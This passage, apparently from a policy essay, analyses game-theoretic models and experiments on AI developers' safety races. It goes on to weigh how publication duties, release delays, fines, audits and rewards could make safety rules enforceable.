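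The dilemma depends partly on how the model counts payoffs. Averaging them per round favors finishing early, as if the winner could immediately start another race. If payoffs are totaled over the whole race, a developer in the example that works unsafely against a safe rival expects about 4,060, less than the 5,100 it would earn if both worked safely. Against an unsafe rival, it expects about 2,050 from unsafe work and only 40 from safe work. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, so trust could sustain safety. With per-round averaging, even complete trust would not, because working unsafely against a safe rival still gives a higher average payoff.

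### Adding commitments and punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers who can sign a safety commitment beforehand. The commitment takes effect only if both sign. Each developer follows one of five strategies, listed here under descriptive names.

| Strategy | Signs? | If both have signed | If not |
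|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Yes | Works safely, never punishes | Works unsafely |
| Punisher | Yes | Works safely, punishes a cheat | Works unsafely |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely |
| Safe outsider | No | – | Works safely |
| Open racer | No | – | Works unsafely |

Punishment slows the offender. In one version of the game, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still wins. If punishing reduced the punisher's speed by 1, the punisher would stand still while the cheat moved slowly ahead. When an institution does the punishing, no competitor has to slow down to punish another, and the game no longer includes a punisher strategy.

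When developers could punish each other, those who raced without promising safety took over if the risk of disaster was low, those who punished took over if it was intermediate, and those who worked safely without making a promise took over if it was high. Developers who broke their promises survived only where punishing others greatly set back the punisher. Punishment by an institution led to similar levels of safety. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not a developer had promised to avoid it, suppressed risk-taking even where developers gained from it. The main result is that optional commitments avoided this problem. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs, so a strategy can count as beneficial in these models while endangering everyone else.

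Open racers lose in the middle range because punishers also work unsafely against anyone who won't sign. Refusing to sign therefore gives them no lead, while two punishers who meet earn 51 each instead of 30.8. This commitment works for pairs, but in a larger group one refusal could release everyone from it. If five developers each independently sign with 90 percent probability, all five sign only 59 percent of the time. Han and colleagues leave commitments among more than two players to later work. A binding law has an advantage here because it stays in force when one company objects.

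The model also assumes that players notice a broken commitment and can punish it during the race. If a developer learns of a rival's violation a year later, after the rival has captured the market, it is too late to punish it during the race. All the payoffs are assumptions rather than estimates from real companies, so the thresholds of 33 and 78 percent do not measure actual risk.

### What later experiments and models add

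In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a shorter version in pairs, with the same market payoffs and a prize of 100. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could lose everything, and unsafe choices raised that chance, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

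The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose unsafe work about as often with a 90 percent maximum as with a 60 percent one, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players responded to their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just worked safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just worked unsafely. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less robust.

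This looks like conditional cooperation under competition, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the associations may not be causal. The experiment also involved no law, so it can't show whether a sense of duty to obey one would have restrained anyone. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race in groups of two to five and found no consistent effect of group size. Some models could recite the rules but kept poor track of the game, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how executives would act.

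Theory suggests that a small industry is safer than a crowded one. In the 2019 model, more competitors widened the dilemma zone, because a larger group was more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence. When the same total resources were spread across more firms, a larger share went to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they raced even though they expected success to leave them worse off. Still, a dilemma can arise with only two developers, so a small industry doesn't guarantee restraint.

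### Arguments for and against expecting restraint

Optimists can point out that a few companies have made public promises that journalists and former employees can check, and that their leaders have asked for binding rules. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and suggested letting the government block training runs and releases. A company that planned to ignore safety rules would have little reason to ask for a regulator that could stop its products.

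A developer might have a reason to ask for sanctions on itself if the rules would hurt its competitors more. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small firms can't. Supporting a law also demands little of a developer until legislators pass it. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day but did not explain what would happen to violators, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the outlet's report. A developer's request for a specific sanction on itself is better evidence of good intentions than a general call for regulation, but weaker evidence than obeying a rule that hurts it.

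Pessimists argue that if the first company to reach a breakthrough dominates the industry for years, neither a sense of duty nor any likely fine will outweigh that reward. They add that a company can hide a failed test or rewrite the plan that required the test, and that foreign rivals may be entirely beyond the law's reach. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the two superpowers.

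*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly assume a winner-take-all race, although several advanced systems could coexist. In that case, a developer that releases six weeks late might lose some sales but not the whole market. Legislators can also reduce developers' secrecy and their freedom to write their own rules by sending in outside evaluators and setting some tests in law.

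Foreign competition is harder to address. A law can cover foreign companies that sell in the country, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving the newest AI chips only to developers that accept oversight. Neither measure restrains a company that has its own chips and sells elsewhere. Even if that company is too far behind to take customers, conditional cooperators at home can cite its freedom from the rules as a reason to disobey them.

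### Publishing a plan and delaying a release

These objections matter much more for some duties than for others. The table compares a duty to publish a safety plan with a duty to delay a release when the model fails a test. The costs and the 25 percent chance of detection are illustrative, and both duties carry California's maximum fine for one violation.

| | Publish a safety plan | Delay after a failed test |
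|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying | $3 million | $100 million |
| Chance of a fine for disobeying | Close to 100% | 25% |
| Expected fine | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Gap that duty and reputation must fill | $2 million | $99.75 million |

Excess compliance is far more plausible for the requirement to publish a plan, because motives other than fines have to supply only a fiftieth as much incentive. Anyone can see whether a company has published a plan, so customers can ask about a missing one and rivals can tell who has complied. A company can also publish a plan without changing how it works, as many British firms did with their modern slavery statements.

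A delay after a failed test has none of these advantages. Conditional cooperation helps less than it would if every developer had to wait, because rivals whose models pass can keep selling. The managers who must decide whether the model failed are also under pressure to release it.

Companies' research choices fit the same pattern. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes products more helpful, and none were about limiting the damage from an AI system that its developer doesn't trust. The count leaves out unpublished work, so it is only weak evidence that commercial benefit determines which safety work gets done.

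### Making a costly duty enforceable

A delay rule depends on test results that outsiders can trust. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that runs the test ten times and reports only the best result has a 65 percent chance of reporting a pass. An evaluator therefore has to see every run. UA.News reports that Amodei proposes placing independent experts inside companies, with the same access as employees. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suggests a whistleblower programme like those of American financial regulators, which could help uncover violations that evaluators miss.

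The pass mark also has to be hard to game. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that providers can game some requirements by randomising. For example, a rule might require a model to be at least 75 percent accurate for every group of users. If one model scores 95 percent for men and 65 percent for women, and another does the reverse, both fail. But a provider that sends each query to one of them at random scores 80 percent for both groups and passes.

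Better detection still needs a larger penalty behind it. The table shows the fine that would make a $100 million delay worthwhile.

| Chance of paying the fine | Fine needed if nothing else matters | Fine needed if duty and reputation are worth $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $400 million | $280 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $140 million |
| 90% | $111 million | $78 million |

Publicity can reduce the fine needed. If the regulator published every failed test and what the company did next, and this raised the value of the other motives to $60 million, the fine needed at a 25 percent chance would fall to $160 million. The announcements would also show rivals which companies had waited. But publicity can't replace the fine, because its effect is limited when customers are indifferent to harm to strangers. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models developers and the users who monitor them,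 likewise finds that safe conduct lasts when complying is clearly more attractive than risking sanctions.

Large fines give companies a new reason to hide mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour that can lower the penalty for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and fix it. If the fine is $400 million and the chance of discovery is 25 percent, hiding a violation costs $100 million on average, so a company would gain by disclosing it if that cut the fine to $50 million. If the fine were only $1 million, even a full amnesty would save the company just $250,000 on average, probably less than the bad publicity would cost. The discount must exclude deliberate violations, or a company could earn $100 million by releasing a model early, then disclose the violation and pay only $50 million.

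Rewards can also encourage compliance. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found that punishing unsafe developers could slow them down but could also stifle innovation, while rewarding safe ones sometimes increased both speed and safety. Early access to scarce chips could be one such reward, if the government could withdraw it from a company that released a model that had failed a test.

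The most direct remedy is to require approval before release. Selling an unapproved model would be as easy to spot as failing to publish a plan, so a fine slightly above $100 million, or an order to stop selling, could be enough. Verification would still be necessary, since a developer could rig a test to get approval.
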